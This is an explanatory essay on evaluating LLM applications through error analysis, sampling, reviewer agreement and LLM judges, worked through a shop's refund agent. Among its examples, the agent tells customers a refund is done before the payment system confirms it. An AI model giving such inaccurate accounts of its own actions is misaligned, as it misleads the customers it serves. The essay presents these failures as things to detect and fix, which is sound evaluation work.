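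Writing some criteria down before reading gives a team something to check later changes against. If a reviewer wants to relax a rule, the others can ask whether the original rule was wrong or whether the system just breaks it often. Without the earlier version, they may not notice that the standard has changed. But *AI Evals* warns that reviewers who start with a detailed rubric can become so occupied with its items that they miss problems outside it. Both concerns are reasonable, but none of these studies randomly assigned experts to write first or read first and then compared how well each group's criteria identified bad outputs that neither group had seen.

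### Changing criteria and unsteady verdicts

People can change their verdict without changing their criteria. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas in two rounds, usually a few weeks apart. Each round included six ideas from an AI system and one human-written idea, which was the same both times. The researchers didn't know that one idea would be repeated.

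Their two ratings of that idea agreed only moderately, with an intraclass correlation of 0.59 (it would be 1 if everyone repeated their score exactly). By the study's estimate, one person's score would have to move by about 4.4 points on the ten-point scale before anyone could confidently call the change real. The average score rose by 0.44 points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.12 to 1.01, so there may have been no general shift. The researchers also rated each idea on eight qualities, such as originality and clarity. The weight they gave each quality in their overall score did not change significantly.

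Despite the paper's title, this is better evidence of unsteady ratings than of drift in a particular direction. The scientists seem to have kept roughly the same priorities but applied them inconsistently. Some of the revisions in the EvalGen study may also have come from ordinary inconsistency, and would have been different on another day.

The inconsistency matters for automation. Between the rounds, the researchers tuned an automatic evaluator to the first set of ratings and used it to choose the AI ideas for the second. The new ideas scored 0.29 points higher, but the score for the unchanged idea rose by more. After the researchers subtracted each person's change on the repeated idea, the gain became a loss of 0.16 points, with an interval from −0.77 to 0.45. This doesn't prove that the tuning was useless, since a single repeated idea per person is a noisy measure. Without the repeated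 idea, however, the researchers could easily have reported a false gain.

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) provides much stronger evidence of a real trend, from a larger group. It analysed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for one answer, a tie or "both are bad". It covered only models that stayed the same from May 2023 to August 2024. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an overall average of 17.1%. The share also rose among votes from the same network address, which the study used as a stand-in for a single voter. In 2024, however, the stronger model in each pair continued to win about the same share of the votes that chose a winner.

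People had become harder to satisfy, but their view of which model was better stayed much the same. Experience of grading on the site can't fully explain this, because people who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote. Chen and colleagues suggest that people had got used to better AI, although they can't separate this from other changes over the same months. Their result concerns people's general standard, whereas the EvalGen participants changed particular rules within an hour. Even so, it suggests that reviewers can come to expect more from a criterion such as "explains the refund clearly" while its wording stays the same. A more specific criterion, such as "gives the date when the money will arrive", leaves less room for expectations to shift.

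### Should a team write evaluations before features?

The dispute over eval-driven development is about how far a team should act on criteria it has before reading any outputs. Anthropic recommends writing evaluations first partly because its own teams often build features that will work only if models improve within a few months. When a new model comes out, a team can rerun an evaluation that nearly always failed before and see whether the feature now works. Anthropic also warns that a team that waits too long will have to work out what success means from a system already in use.

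Husain and Shankar object to writing the criteria first partly because it can waste effort on checks for imagined failures that may never happen or may not matter to users. They also describe a support agent that passes refund requests to a human, as company policy requires. An evaluation written from the policy would pass the agent. Only someone who reads the conversations might realise how frustrating the process is for customers.

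The two positions differ less in practice than in their slogans. Anthropic's guide advises teams to begin with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, which they can find in their existing manual checks, bug tracker and support queue. Anthropic describes the same order for Claude Code, which first developed quickly on feedback from employees and users. Evaluations came later, starting with narrow matters such as concision and file edits. Husain and Shankar, besides making their exception for clear constraints, tell teams to treat their initial expectations as a starting point for revision, which assumes that teams have some expectations at the start.

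The two guides also use "evaluation" somewhat differently. Anthropic mostly means a task with a result, such as a refund that the agent should process, which a team can often describe before the agent exists. Husain and Shankar mean a check for a particular kind of failure, which is much harder to predict. The shop could reasonably write the task first and wait to see how the agent fails before building a judge for its explanations. Some disagreement would remain, because Anthropic expects early evaluations to expose vague requirements, while Husain and Shankar expect reading outputs to expose them better. Neither guide compares teams that worked in the two ways.

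Some requirements don't depend on what the outputs look like, most clearly those that come from law, safety limits, company policy, and the formats that other software needs. If the law forbids a medical summary to reveal a patient's identity, a reviewer shouldn't relax that rule, however many summaries break it. The same goes for a dietitian's limit on how fast a patient may safely lose weight, or a requirement that another program be able to open a data file. Anthropic's sample evaluation for a refund agent includes an identity check and a maximum refund of 100, both of which a shop could set before building the agent.

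The sample also limits the conversation to ten turns, which is harder to justify in advance. Ten might be more than a simple refund needs but too few for a customer who can't find the order number. To set such limits, one EvalGen participant sensibly suggested plotting the lengths of a batch of outputs, then checking whether the unusually long ones have other faults, such as rambling. The team can know beforehand that it wants short conversations, then use real ones to set the limit.

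Even a fixed requirement needs a check that works on real outputs. The prompt banned hashtags from the beginning, but two people interpreted the ban in opposite ways, and the code enforced only one interpretation. The medical transcripts had simple criteria, such as a word count, a list of required fields and a ban on personal information, but the finished checks still missed two thirds of the bad outputs.

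## How is a first manual review carried out?

The usual procedure for a first review is error analysis, in which the reviewer reads traces, notes what went wrong, then groups and counts the notes. A spreadsheet with one row per trace is enough.

Suppose the shop's refund agent has handled 5,000 conversations. The manager of the refund desk picks 100 at random and reads them all. Of these, 66 pass and 34 fail.

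### Reading and taking notes

Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*, recommend starting with a varied set of traces. If all 100 came from the same Monday morning, half of them might concern one late delivery. A random draw from the whole log avoids this. A team with no users yet must invent the requests. *AI Evals* suggests choosing a few ways requests differ, such as the type of problem and the customer's mood, and writing 20 combinations by hand. A language model can then produce more combinations and turn each into a message for the real system to answer. These traces can reveal failures, but not how often those failures will happen with real customers.

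For each trace, the manager reads the chat and the payment record, records a pass or a fail, and writes a note on what went wrong. Writing these notes freely, without a list of categories to choose from, is called open coding. The notes should be specific, such as "told her the money was coming, but the payment call had returned an error", because "bad answer" will mean nothing a week later. They should cover anything that makes the product worse for the customer, even if the language model is not at fault. In an example from *AI Evals*, a support agent reports that an order has shipped but gives no tracking link, because nobody built a way for it to fetch one.

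Husain and Shankar advise beginners to record only the first failure in each trace, because an early mistake often causes later ones. Suppose an agent opens the wrong order, quotes the wrong price and then refuses a refund because that order is too old. The last two errors result from the first, so counting all three would exaggerate the problem.

Finding the first error in a run can take careful reading. *Failure as a Process* (2026) examined 1,794 runs of coding agents, totaling more than 63,000 steps. The logs recorded every action but did not show where a chain of errors began. Two people therefore read each complete trace to label that point and other features, starting from a model's draft labels.

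The manager waits to explain the failures. The agent may have announced a refund too early because of a vague instruction or a slow payment system, but the team can investigate the cause once it knows which failures matter. Husain and Shankar have found that reviewers write better notes and cover more traces when they postpone the diagnosis. The manager can still record which failure came first, but deciding that it caused the later ones would already be a diagnosis.

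Strick van Linschoten (2025) estimates in *Error analysis to find failure modes*, notes from Husain and Shankar's course, that reviewing 100 traces takes about an hour. That is 36 seconds per trace, which is plausible for short chats but not for coding runs that average 35 steps. According to the notes, Husain called 100 a "magic number" to get people started.

Husain and Shankar currently advise reading at least 30 traces unaided, from a varied pool of about 100. A model can then search the rest of the pool for likely failures, and the reviewer accepts or rejects each suggestion. They want the first 30 read unaided because early suggestions could bias the reviewer. Both figures are rules of thumb from experience. The shop's manager reads all 100 because the shop also wants to know how common each failure is.

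### Turning notes into failure modes

The manager now has 34 notes. The next step, which practitioners call axial coding, is to group similar notes and write a definition for each group. Six of the notes might look like this.

| Trace | Note on the first thing that went wrong | Group |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Says the refund is on its way. Never called the payment system. | Early announcement |
| 31 | "All done!" But the payment call returned an error. | Early announcement |
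| 58 | Tells him he has his money back while the payment is still pending. | Early announcement |
| 44 | She asks twice for a person. Agent keeps offering to help. | No handover |
| 19 | He bought two kettles. Agent refunds the one that works. | Wrong order |
| 23 | Refund is fine, but she also asked if she must return the item. No answer. | Second question |

Traces 7, 31 and 58 could be counted as three failure modes, since the payment system was in a different state each time. The manager groups them because each customer received the same kind of false assurance. An engineer may separate them later if the failures need different repairs.

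Borderline cases help settle the definitions. In another trace, the agent sends the refund request and writes, "I've submitted your refund." The manager judges this accurate, passes the trace, and adds the exception to the definition. The finished list has four failure modes.

| Failure mode | Definition | Does not count | Traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announces a refund early | Tells the customer that a refund has happened or is on its way before the payment system has confirmed it | Saying truthfully that it has submitted a request | 14 |
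| Fails to hand over | Keeps or closes a conversation that policy requires a person to take | Asking one question that the person will need answered | 9 |
| Acts on the wrong order | Refunds, cancels or gives details of an order the customer did not mean | Asking which order the customer means | 6 |
| Ignores a second question | Ends the conversation without addressing something else the customer asked | Saying that it cannot answer and where to ask | 5 |

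After writing the definitions, the manager goes through the 100 traces again, because criteria drift may have made the early labels inconsistent with the later ones.

The definitions need to be narrow enough for someone else to apply. *Evals* (2024), a write-up of an advice session about a text-message service for unpaid carers, includes a sample note that the assistant suggested respite care again without acknowledging last week's discussion of it. The note's category is just "Memory", which leaves out the repeated suggestion. Two reviewers would probably agree more often on whether a reply repeats a suggestion as if it were new than on whether it has a memory problem.

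There is no single correct number of failure modes. *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of language models that codes traces and keeps a running list of categories. With instructions that favoured merging new categories into existing ones, the system produced 20 categories from a set of coding-agent traces. When the researchers gave merging and adding equal weight, it produced 26, although they also turned off early stopping for that run, which may explain part of the increase. A person who likes fine distinctions will also end up with a longer list than one who doesn't, so the number of failure modes is a poor measure of how bad a product is.

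### What the method takes from grounded theory

The names of the coding steps come from grounded theory, which researchers use to build explanations from interviews and observations. In one example from *Grounded Theory Research* (Corbin and Strauss, 1990), which describes the procedures, a patient talks about spreading activities over the morning and resting between shaving and bathing. The researcher labels this "pacing" and gives similar incidents the same label. The researcher can then group "pacing" with "watching one's diet" in a broader category of things people do to control an illness. The researcher keeps comparing new incidents with old ones and splits a category if it contains two different things.

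Error analysis keeps this constant comparison and the principle that every category is provisional until the material supports it, but it changes much of the rest. For Corbin and Strauss, grouping similar incidents is part of open coding. Axial coding then relates a category to the conditions that give rise to it, its context and its consequences, and tests those relationships against more data. For the shop, that would mean asking whether early announcements happen mainly when the payment system is slow, which is close to the diagnosis that Husain and Shankar postpone. They use "axial coding" for the simpler job of grouping. They also leave out selective coding, in which the researcher unites all the categories around a central one. A team that wants a list of things to fix has little need for that step.

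Counting matters less in the original method. Corbin and Strauss do not normally count incidents, and they warn that a researcher who is counting may miss something new and more important. They allow counting later, from the field notes. The manager likewise writes all the notes before counting anything.

Their sampling also has a different aim, which is to cover the variations of a concept rather than represent a whole population. A researcher studying how intense nurses' work is might observe an intensive care unit and then home visits, because the contrast should reveal what makes the work intense. Sampling this way is good for discovering and refining failure modes, but it can't show what share of conversations contain them.

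Grounded theorists disagree about the procedure. *Grounded Theory as a General Research Methodology* recounts that Barney Glaser, one of the two founders, rejected the version in Strauss and Corbin's 1990 textbook as a remodelled method. Error analysis loosely adapts this disputed method, so teams have to judge it by whether it helps them find and fix failures.

### How precise are the counts?

Because the 100 traces are a random sample, the manager can use them to estimate failure rates for all 5,000 conversations. The estimated overall rate is 34%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 25% to 44%, or about 1,300 to 2,200 failed conversations. For early announcements, the estimate is 14%, with an interval of about 9% to 22%.

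This is precise enough to show that early announcements are a serious problem, but not to rank the failure modes reliably. The difference between six wrong orders and five ignored questions means almost nothing, and even the top two, with 14 and 9, could easily swap places in another sample.

The counts also include only the first failure in each trace. If the agent announced a refund early and then ignored a second question, the trace counts only as an early announcement, so the true rate of ignored questions is probably above 5%. If the team fixes the early announcements, the count of ignored questions may rise in the next review even though the agent is no worse at answering them. Husain and Shankar also allow reviewers to record every independent failure, which takes longer but avoids this problem.

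### When to stop, and what the sample can miss

Husain and Shankar advise reviewers to continue until new traces stop revealing new failure modes or changing existing ones. Qualitative researchers call this saturation. Saunders, Sim and colleagues (2017), in *Saturation in qualitative research*, found four meanings of the term in the literature. In Glaser and Strauss's original definition, a category is saturated when more data no longer help the researcher develop it. Other researchers stop when no new categories appear, when they have enough examples of categories chosen beforehand, or when interviews become repetitive. Husain and Shankar's rule combines the original meaning with the absence of new categories.

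Saunders and colleagues point out that any claim of saturation is a prediction about unobserved data. Researchers in one study they cite found no new themes after ten interviews, declared saturation, and then held two more to make sure. Saunders and colleagues prefer to treat saturation as a matter of degree.

A reviewer who reads a random sample of traces can miss a failure mode. If the failure mode occurs in a share *p* of traces, the chance that one random trace does not contain it is 1 − *p*, and the chance that none of *n* random traces contains it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

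| Share of conversations with the failure | Seen at least once in 30 traces | In 100 traces | In 300 traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 5% | 79% | 99% | over 99% |
| 1% | 26% | 63% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 10% | 26% |

Thirty traces are enough to find most of the common failures. But a failure mode that affects 1% of the shop's 5,000 conversations, or about 50, has only a 26% chance of appearing in 30 traces and a 63% chance in 100. If there were ten such failure modes, all unrelated, the manager could expect to see about six of them in 100 traces and would have only about a 1% chance of seeing all ten.

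A reviewer may need to see a failure more than once to recognise a pattern. Fugard and Potts (2015), in *Supporting thinking on sample sizes for thematic analyses*, show how to calculate the sample needed to see a theme several times. They calculate that a researcher needs 29 participants to have an 80% chance of seeing a theme with 10% prevalence at least twice. For a failure that occurs in 1% of traces, the same calculation shows that a reviewer needs about 300 traces.

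The same formula can show how common a failure might be even if the review finds none. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) explain this to surgeons who report operations without a single serious complication. They solve (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 to find the highest risk that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no cases. For samples above about 30, the answer is close to 3/*n*. If a failure never appears in 100 traces, its rate could still be as high as about 3%, or 150 of the shop's conversations. Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb from a major vascular injury. Depending on the series, the true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100.

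Saturation is therefore weak evidence that rare, severe failures are absent. If the agent sends a refund to a stranger's account in five of the 5,000 conversations, a random sample of 100 will miss all five about nine times in ten, and the manager may well reach saturation without knowing about these refunds. Even after 30 traces in a row with nothing new, about 10% of all conversations could still contain unseen failure modes. That figure is optimistic, because a reviewer who stops at the first such run may just have been lucky.

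A reviewer may also miss a failure that is in the sample. *(I Can't Get No) Saturation* (van Rijnsoever, 2017) treats the probability of observing something as partly dependent on the researcher's skill. If a reviewer notices only half the cases of a failure that occurs in 1% of traces, the chance of finding it at least once in 100 traces falls from 63% to 39%.

*A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research* objects to using probability formulas for this kind of work, because most qualitative researchers choose their participants for a purpose, not at random, and because open-ended answers don't divide neatly into categories. The first objection matters less for a team that can draw traces at random from a complete log, but the second still applies, because a failure mode has no definite frequency until somebody has defined it.

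Lu and colleagues show how much a claim of saturation can depend on the stopping rule. Their system read traces in rounds of 30 and stopped when, for two rounds in a row, new categories made up less than 20% of the changes to its list. With a limit of 10%, one of the models needed an average of seven more rounds, or about 210 more traces. Under either limit, the system can stop while a few new categories are still appearing.

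The shop is more likely to find severe failures if it lists the ones it can imagine and looks for them directly. A few lines of code could compare the account that paid for each order with the account that received the refund, across all 5,000 conversations. The team can also write requests meant to provoke the failure. Neither method helps with a severe failure that nobody has thought of, so a larger random sample still has some value.

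### Random, clustered and targeted samples

A team can choose traces in several ways, and the choice determines which conclusions it can draw.

| Sample | How the shop might draw it | Main strength | Main weakness | Can it support an estimate of frequency? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Every conversation has the same chance | Shows the usual mix of successes and failures | A small sample misses rare cases | Yes |
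| Clustered | Group similar conversations and read some from each group | Covers unusual kinds of request | Depends on how the software forms the groups | Only with random choice inside each group and weighting by group size |
| Targeted | Pick complaints, very long conversations or traces that a model has flagged | Finds more examples of a suspected failure | Favours problems that the team already knows how to look for | Not by itself |

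When traces are sampled by cluster, each cluster's failure rate has to be weighted by its share of the log. Suppose the shop's log has 4,000 short conversations and 1,000 long ones, and the manager reads 50 random traces from each group. If 13 of the short ones fail (26%) and 33 of the long ones fail (66%), the estimated failure rate for the whole log is 0.8 × 26% + 0.2 × 66%, or 34%. The unweighted rate, 46%, is too high because long conversations make up half of the sample but only a fifth of the log. If the manager or a model had picked the most interesting traces from each group instead, weighting could not correct the estimate.

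A targeted sample can't give a rate for the whole product. If 40 of 50 customer complaints involve early announcements, the manager still doesn't know how common the problem is overall, because many affected customers may not have complained or even realised that the refund hadn't happened. The exception is a search that reliably finds every case in the log, such as the comparison of accounts, because the team can count the results.

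Van Rijnsoever's simulations show why targeted samples are still attractive. They used imaginary populations of 5,000 sources, such as interviewees or documents, with up to 101 pieces of information spread among them. When an average piece appeared in fewer than 10% of the sources, a researcher choosing at random generally needed more than 1,000 sources to have a 95% chance of seeing every piece at least once, while one who always picked a source with something new needed about 46.

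The comparison makes deliberate selection look better than it should, because the simulation did not count the sources that the researcher rejected for having nothing new. With traces, a person or a program would have to examine each one before rejecting it. Deliberate selection also produced fewer repeated examples, which reviewers need to define a failure mode well.

It is also unclear whether clustering finds more than random sampling. Lu and colleagues tried four sampling methods on coding-agent traces: random choice, two methods based on clusters, and one that took account of the categories found so far. They ran each method three times, and none was consistently best. Random choice reached saturation in the fewest rounds and produced a similar number of categories. Models categorized the traces in this test, so human reviewers might get different results, but the finding gives a team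 little reason to delay a first review until it has a more sophisticated sampling method.

*AI Evals* recommends starting with exploration and relying more on targeted signals as the team learns, while keeping some random traces in every batch. If the shop does this, it should record how it chose each trace. Otherwise, someone may combine all the labels and report a failure rate that depends mostly on which traces the team read.

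### One reviewer or several?

Husain and Shankar recommend that most small and medium-sized companies give the final say to one domain expert, whom they call a "benevolent dictator". For a legal product this might be a lawyer, and for the shop it is the refund desk manager. With one person deciding, the labels follow one standard and the team avoids long arguments. Husain and Shankar suspect that a product's scope is too broad if it takes five experts to judge one conversation. Large organisations and products that serve different cultures may need several reviewers.

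Engineers are still likely to notice technical faults, and outsiders can spot problems such as a chatbot that gets confused when people send several short messages in a row. But Husain and Shankar generally oppose sending the work to an outside labelling company, because its staff don't know the product and the team loses the chance to learn from the traces. A team can instead hire experts to work with it, as AnkiHub did when it hired fourth-year medical students to evaluate its system for medical content.

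When several people review, the team needs to know how much the reviewers agree. The simplest measure is the percentage of traces that get the same label, but some of that agreement would happen by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Suppose a colleague of the manager labels the same 100 traces without seeing the manager's labels.

| | Colleague: fail | Colleague: pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
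| Manager: fail | 26 | 8 | 34 |
| Manager: pass | 4 | 62 | 66 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 26 + 62 = 88 traces, so the observed agreement is 0.88. If each had given out the same number of fails and passes at random, both would have said "fail" on 0.34 × 0.30 = 10.2% of traces and "pass" on 0.66 × 0.70 = 46.2%. The agreement expected by chance is therefore 0.564. Kappa is the observed agreement beyond chance, divided by the most agreement beyond chance that was possible:

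κ = (0.88 − 0.564) / (1 − 0.564) = 0.72

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. In a check by Lu and colleagues, two graduate students judged whether 100 pairs of category definitions matched. They agreed on 87% of the pairs, with a kappa of 0.74. Their raw agreement was slightly lower than the shop's, but their kappa was slightly higher. This is because their matches and non-matches were more evenly balanced, so they would have agreed less often by chance.

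Percent agreement and kappa can differ greatly when failures are rare. If two reviewers each fail 5 of 100 traces but only one of those traces is the same, they agree on 92% of the traces, yet kappa is only 0.16. Of the 92 traces they agree on, 91 are ones they both passed.

Two reviewers can share a mistaken assumption, so a high kappa does not show that their labels are right. Kappa can also be high because the reviewers were not fully independent. *Failure as a Process* reports kappas from 0.78 to 0.94, but both reviewers checked the same draft labels from Claude Opus 4.6, which may have pulled them towards the same answers. A kappa may also cover only some of a study's labels. In *Where Do the Tokens Go?* (2026), a study of agents that look for software vulnerabilities, two authors labelled what the agent was doing at each turn in 20 pilot traces, with a kappa of 0.81. One author alone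 then decided what had gone wrong in the 67 unsuccessful runs, so the kappa does not measure agreement on the failure categories.

The 12 traces on which the manager and the colleague disagree are more useful than the kappa. *AI Evals* advises reviewers to label independently, then discuss which part of the definition caused each disagreement and what rule would settle it. They then update the definition and relabel the affected traces. If they still can't agree, the expert decides and records the reason. Several of the shop's disagreements might concern customers who had to ask three times for a person before the agent handed over, because the policy requires a handover but doesn't say how soon.

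Having one person decide avoids these disputes but may also hide the disagreement behind them. In *MultEval*, Chiang, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) argue that criteria from one person carry that person's assumptions and priorities into the automated judge. The refund manager may consider a brief refusal efficient, while someone who deals with complaints knows it makes customers angry. If only the manager labels traces, such refusals will pass, and any judge the shop tunes to those labels will pass them too.

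Chiang and colleagues interviewed ten people who had worked in teams that evaluate language models. One dominant person or group usually had the final say over a team's criteria. One participant said colleagues chose only requirements they thought the model could meet. The researchers then watched four teaching experts write criteria for a chatbot that advises instructors. The experts first worked alone for ten minutes and then pooled their lists. One expert guessed that each would have written two or three criteria alone, compared with the seven they produced together.

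The same session also shows why teams want somebody in charge. At first the four experts resisted choosing an administrator because they considered themselves equals. They appointed one shortly after they began writing the shared criteria, but that person saw the job as organising the work, not deciding disputes. The study had no comparison with people working alone, and a longer list is not necessarily a better one. The four also came from the same university and shared a professional outlook, so a more mixed team might have disagreed much more.

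Corbin and Strauss likewise recommend that researchers test their concepts on colleagues to guard against bias. One person can still make the final decision. The shop could ask someone from complaints to label 30 of the traces independently before the definitions are final, and the manager could then settle any differences. This would take perhaps half an hour and could reveal assumptions the manager hadn't thought to question.

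### Pass or fail, or a score?

Husain and Shankar recommend pass/fail labels over scores from 1 to 5. People can disagree about the difference between a 3 and a 4, and an unsure reviewer can avoid a decision by choosing the middle score. Pass/fail labels are quicker to give, and the reviewer has to decide what counts as a pass. If the shop wants to track gradual improvement, it can split a broad quality into several yes-or-no questions, for example by checking separately whether a reply gives the amount, the date and the method of payment.

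Scores can be noisy. When the Duke researchers rated the same research idea twice, their second rating often differed considerably from their first. They did not also give pass/fail verdicts, but those might have changed too, since an idea near the threshold could easily pass the first time and fail the second.

Husain and Shankar also argue that detecting a difference between two systems takes a larger sample with scores than with pass/fail labels, but this is doubtful as a general rule. A five-point scale records more information if reviewers use it consistently, so a smaller sample may be enough. The argument holds only if they use the scale so inconsistently that the noise outweighs the extra information. For example, if a change to the refund agent improves its worst explanations from 1 to 3, but the shop requires a 4 to pass, the average score rises while the pass rate stays the same.

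Pass/fail labels seem better than numeric scores for a first review, because the aim is to define what counts as a failure, and a score of 2 doesn't show whether an output failed. Their main weakness is that they treat all failures alike. An ignored question about return postage and a refund for the wrong order each count as one fail, so the manager should also note how much each failure harmed the customer or the shop.

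## Which failures should be automated, and with what kind of check?

The manager now has a count for each of the four failure modes, but a small correction to the product can eliminate some failures. *AI Evals* advises teams to make such corrections first and to automate checks only for failures that persist. Many teams discover that they never told the model what they wanted, such as short replies. A check for long replies would keep reporting a problem that one sentence in the prompt could fix.

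If a failure persists after the correction, the team writes a code check if a rule can detect it, or builds a judge if detecting it takes judgement. Failures that justify neither can wait for the next reading.

This order mostly reflects how much work each check takes. A code check with one rule may need only a few examples that should pass and a few that should fail, plus any edge cases from the review. For a judge, *AI Evals* recommends 100 to 200 labelled examples for each failure mode, including at least 50 failures, and says to expect weekly maintenance by developers, product managers and experts. The refund agent missed a handover in 9 of 100 traces, so the manager would need to read about 560 random traces to find 50 missed handovers. It ignored a second question in 5 of 100, so finding 50 of those failures would take about 1,000 traces. A targeted search would be faster, but judges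 for rare failures still take a lot of work to build.

A severe failure can justify the expense even if it is rare. *AI Evals* gives the example of a judge that checks whether a legal assistant leaks confidential information, and recommends running the judge before every release even if all the tests pass. However, the team should first provoke the failure at least once, because otherwise it may be paying to guard against something that doesn't happen.

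| Failure mode | Traces out of 100 | Usual harm | Can a rule decide? | What the shop does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announces a refund early | 14 | Customer waits for money that may never come | Partly | Changes the instruction and counts again |
| Fails to hand over | 9 | Customer with a serious problem can't reach a person | No | Builds a judge |
| Acts on the wrong order | 6 | Money goes out for the wrong item | Yes, if the right order is on record | Writes a code check |
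| Ignores a second question | 5 | Customer has to write again | No | Waits for the next reading |

The third most frequent failure gets an automated check immediately because the check takes little effort and the mistake costs money. The most frequent failure doesn't get one yet.

### Early announcements: a new instruction and a new count

Suppose the agent has instructions to reassure customers but none about the payment system. The manager adds an instruction to announce a refund only after the payment system has confirmed it, then reads 100 new traces.

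If the count falls from 14 to 9, the manager shouldn't conclude much, because two samples of this size would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time even if nothing had changed. A fall from 14 to 2 would be convincing evidence of improvement, but the true rate could still be anywhere from about 0.6% to 7%, or up to 350 conversations in 5,000. The manager should also check whether the agent has become so cautious that it no longer tells customers about refunds that did go through.

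If early announcements persist, code can find every conversation without a confirmed refund. But recognising that "All done!" announces a refund takes judgement, so the shop would need a judge for those conversations. The shop could also stop the model from announcing refunds at all and have the payment system send the confirmation.

### Wrong orders: a code check

The shop can prepare a test in which a customer has bought two kettles and wants a refund for the broken one. The test writer knows which order is correct, so code can check that the database contains exactly one refund, for that order. *AI Evals* suggests checking the choice of tool, the details passed to it, the tool's response and the resulting state separately, because this shows where a run went wrong.

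In a live conversation, nobody has recorded in advance which kettle the customer means. The shop could change the product so that the agent displays the orders and the customer taps one. Code can then compare the tapped order with the one the agent is about to refund, and block the payment if they differ. *AI Evals* uses the term "guardrail" for a check that runs before the customer sees a result. A guardrail has to be fast and must hardly ever block a correct action, because every false alarm affects a customer.

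Both versions grade the result, so the agent can find the order by email address or order number. A rule that prescribed the steps could fail good runs, as Mohammadi's fixed sequence of tool calls did. The shop should grade a step only if skipping it would be wrong even when the result is correct, as with getting the customer's approval or checking their identity.

### Missed handovers: a judge

Customers ask for a person in many ways. A search for the word "person" would miss "Is there anyone I can ring?" and would wrongly flag "My husband is the person who ordered it." The manager first makes the policy clearer about how soon the agent must hand over, and adds this to the agent's instructions. Suppose that missed handovers still appear in the next batch of traces. A judge is now worth building, and its prompt might read:

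> Decide whether a shop's support agent failed to hand a conversation over to a person. Judge nothing else. Ignore the agent's tone and whether any refund was correct.
>
> The agent must hand over if the customer asks for a person, in any words, or says that a product has injured someone. Before handing over, it may ask one question that the person will need answered.
>
> Answer FAIL if the policy required a handover and the agent kept the conversation, closed it, or promised a handover that does not appear in the handover log. Answer PASS if the agent handed over as the policy requires, or if the policy did not require a handover. Answer UNKNOWN if the evidence is incomplete or too unclear to decide.
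>
> Example of FAIL: A customer says she would rather talk to somebody about her late parcel. The agent offers to track it. She asks again, and the agent sends a tracking link and closes the conversation. The log shows no handover.
>
> Example of PASS: A customer asks if he can ring someone about a broken lamp. The agent asks for his order number. He gives it, and the log shows a handover immediately afterwards.
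>
> Use only the messages and the handover log below. First quote the message that made a handover necessary, or write "none". Then write PASS, FAIL or UNKNOWN on a new line.
>
> [The software inserts the messages and the handover log here.]

The judge's prompt covers one failure mode because, according to *AI Evals*, the most common mistake with judges is using one judge to check for too many kinds of error. Anthropic likewise recommends a separate judge for each aspect of quality. With a single failure mode, the team also knows what to investigate when the failure rate rises.

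The definition includes the manager's rule about asking one question because reviewers might otherwise disagree about how soon the agent must hand over. The examples are deliberately borderline. In the failing one, the customer never uses the word "person", and in the passing one, the agent asks a question before it hands over. If the examples come from real traces, the shop must leave those traces out when it tests the judge.

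The judge needs the handover log because an agent can promise to fetch a colleague and then not do it. It doesn't need the payment records or the customer's order history. *AI Evals* warns that irrelevant context can make a judge less accurate, and suggests removing one piece at a time and checking the verdicts against human labels.

The shop can compare a pass/fail answer directly with the manager's labels. The "unknown" option follows Anthropic's advice to give a judge an alternative to inventing an answer when it lacks information. A person should read the conversations marked "unknown", because if the shop dropped them, its failure rate would cover only the conversations that were easy to judge. The quotation is meant to make the verdict quicker to check.

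The shop also needs tests in which the agent should not hand the conversation to a person. If every test customer needs a person, an agent that hands over every conversation will get a perfect score. Anthropic faced a similar problem when it built evaluations for web search in Claude. It included questions that called for a search, such as the weather, and questions the model could answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. Finding the right balance took many rounds of changes to both the prompts and the evaluation.

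The handover judge can't detect unnecessary handovers, because it passes every conversation in which the policy didn't require a handover. The shop can test the agent on some routine requests, such as a customer asking where a parcel is, and use code to check that the handover log stays empty. It can also track the share of live conversations that the agent hands over, and read some of those conversations if the share suddenly rises.

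### Ignored second questions: the next reading

An ignored question is annoying, but the customer can usually ask again. Code can't reliably tell whether a reply has answered a question, and a judge would need examples from many traces. The next reading will give a better estimate of how often this happens than the present count, which covers only first failures. Some of these failures may also disappear if the shop changes its model or prompt before then. If the failure turns out to be more common or more harmful than expected, the shop can build a judge then.

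### General scores such as "helpfulness"

Many evaluation tools include ready-made scores for qualities such as helpfulness and coherence. The shop can't rely on one of these for everything, because "Your refund is on its way" sounds helpful whether or not the refund exists, and a correct refusal may sound unhelpful. The score also combines unrelated problems, so if it rises from 3.2 to 3.7, the manager can't tell whether fewer refunds went to the wrong order or the replies just became friendlier.

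*AI Evals* makes a similar objection to scores that measure how closely an output resembles a reference text. If an estate agent's assistant proposes an unavailable viewing time, such a score won't detect the error, but a simple code check could. The guide does consider similarity measures useful for search and recommendation.

A team that wants a single number can report the share of test cases that pass every check. Anthropic also recommends partial credit, because an agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to issue the refund is better than one that fails immediately. The shop can do both if it keeps the result of each check.

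General scores are more useful for finding traces to read. The manager could sort the 5,000 conversations by helpfulness and read the lowest 30, or read high-scoring conversations with no confirmed refund, where a friendly reply may hide a missing payment. The manager would still judge each trace by reading it.

### From hand coding to an automatic annotator

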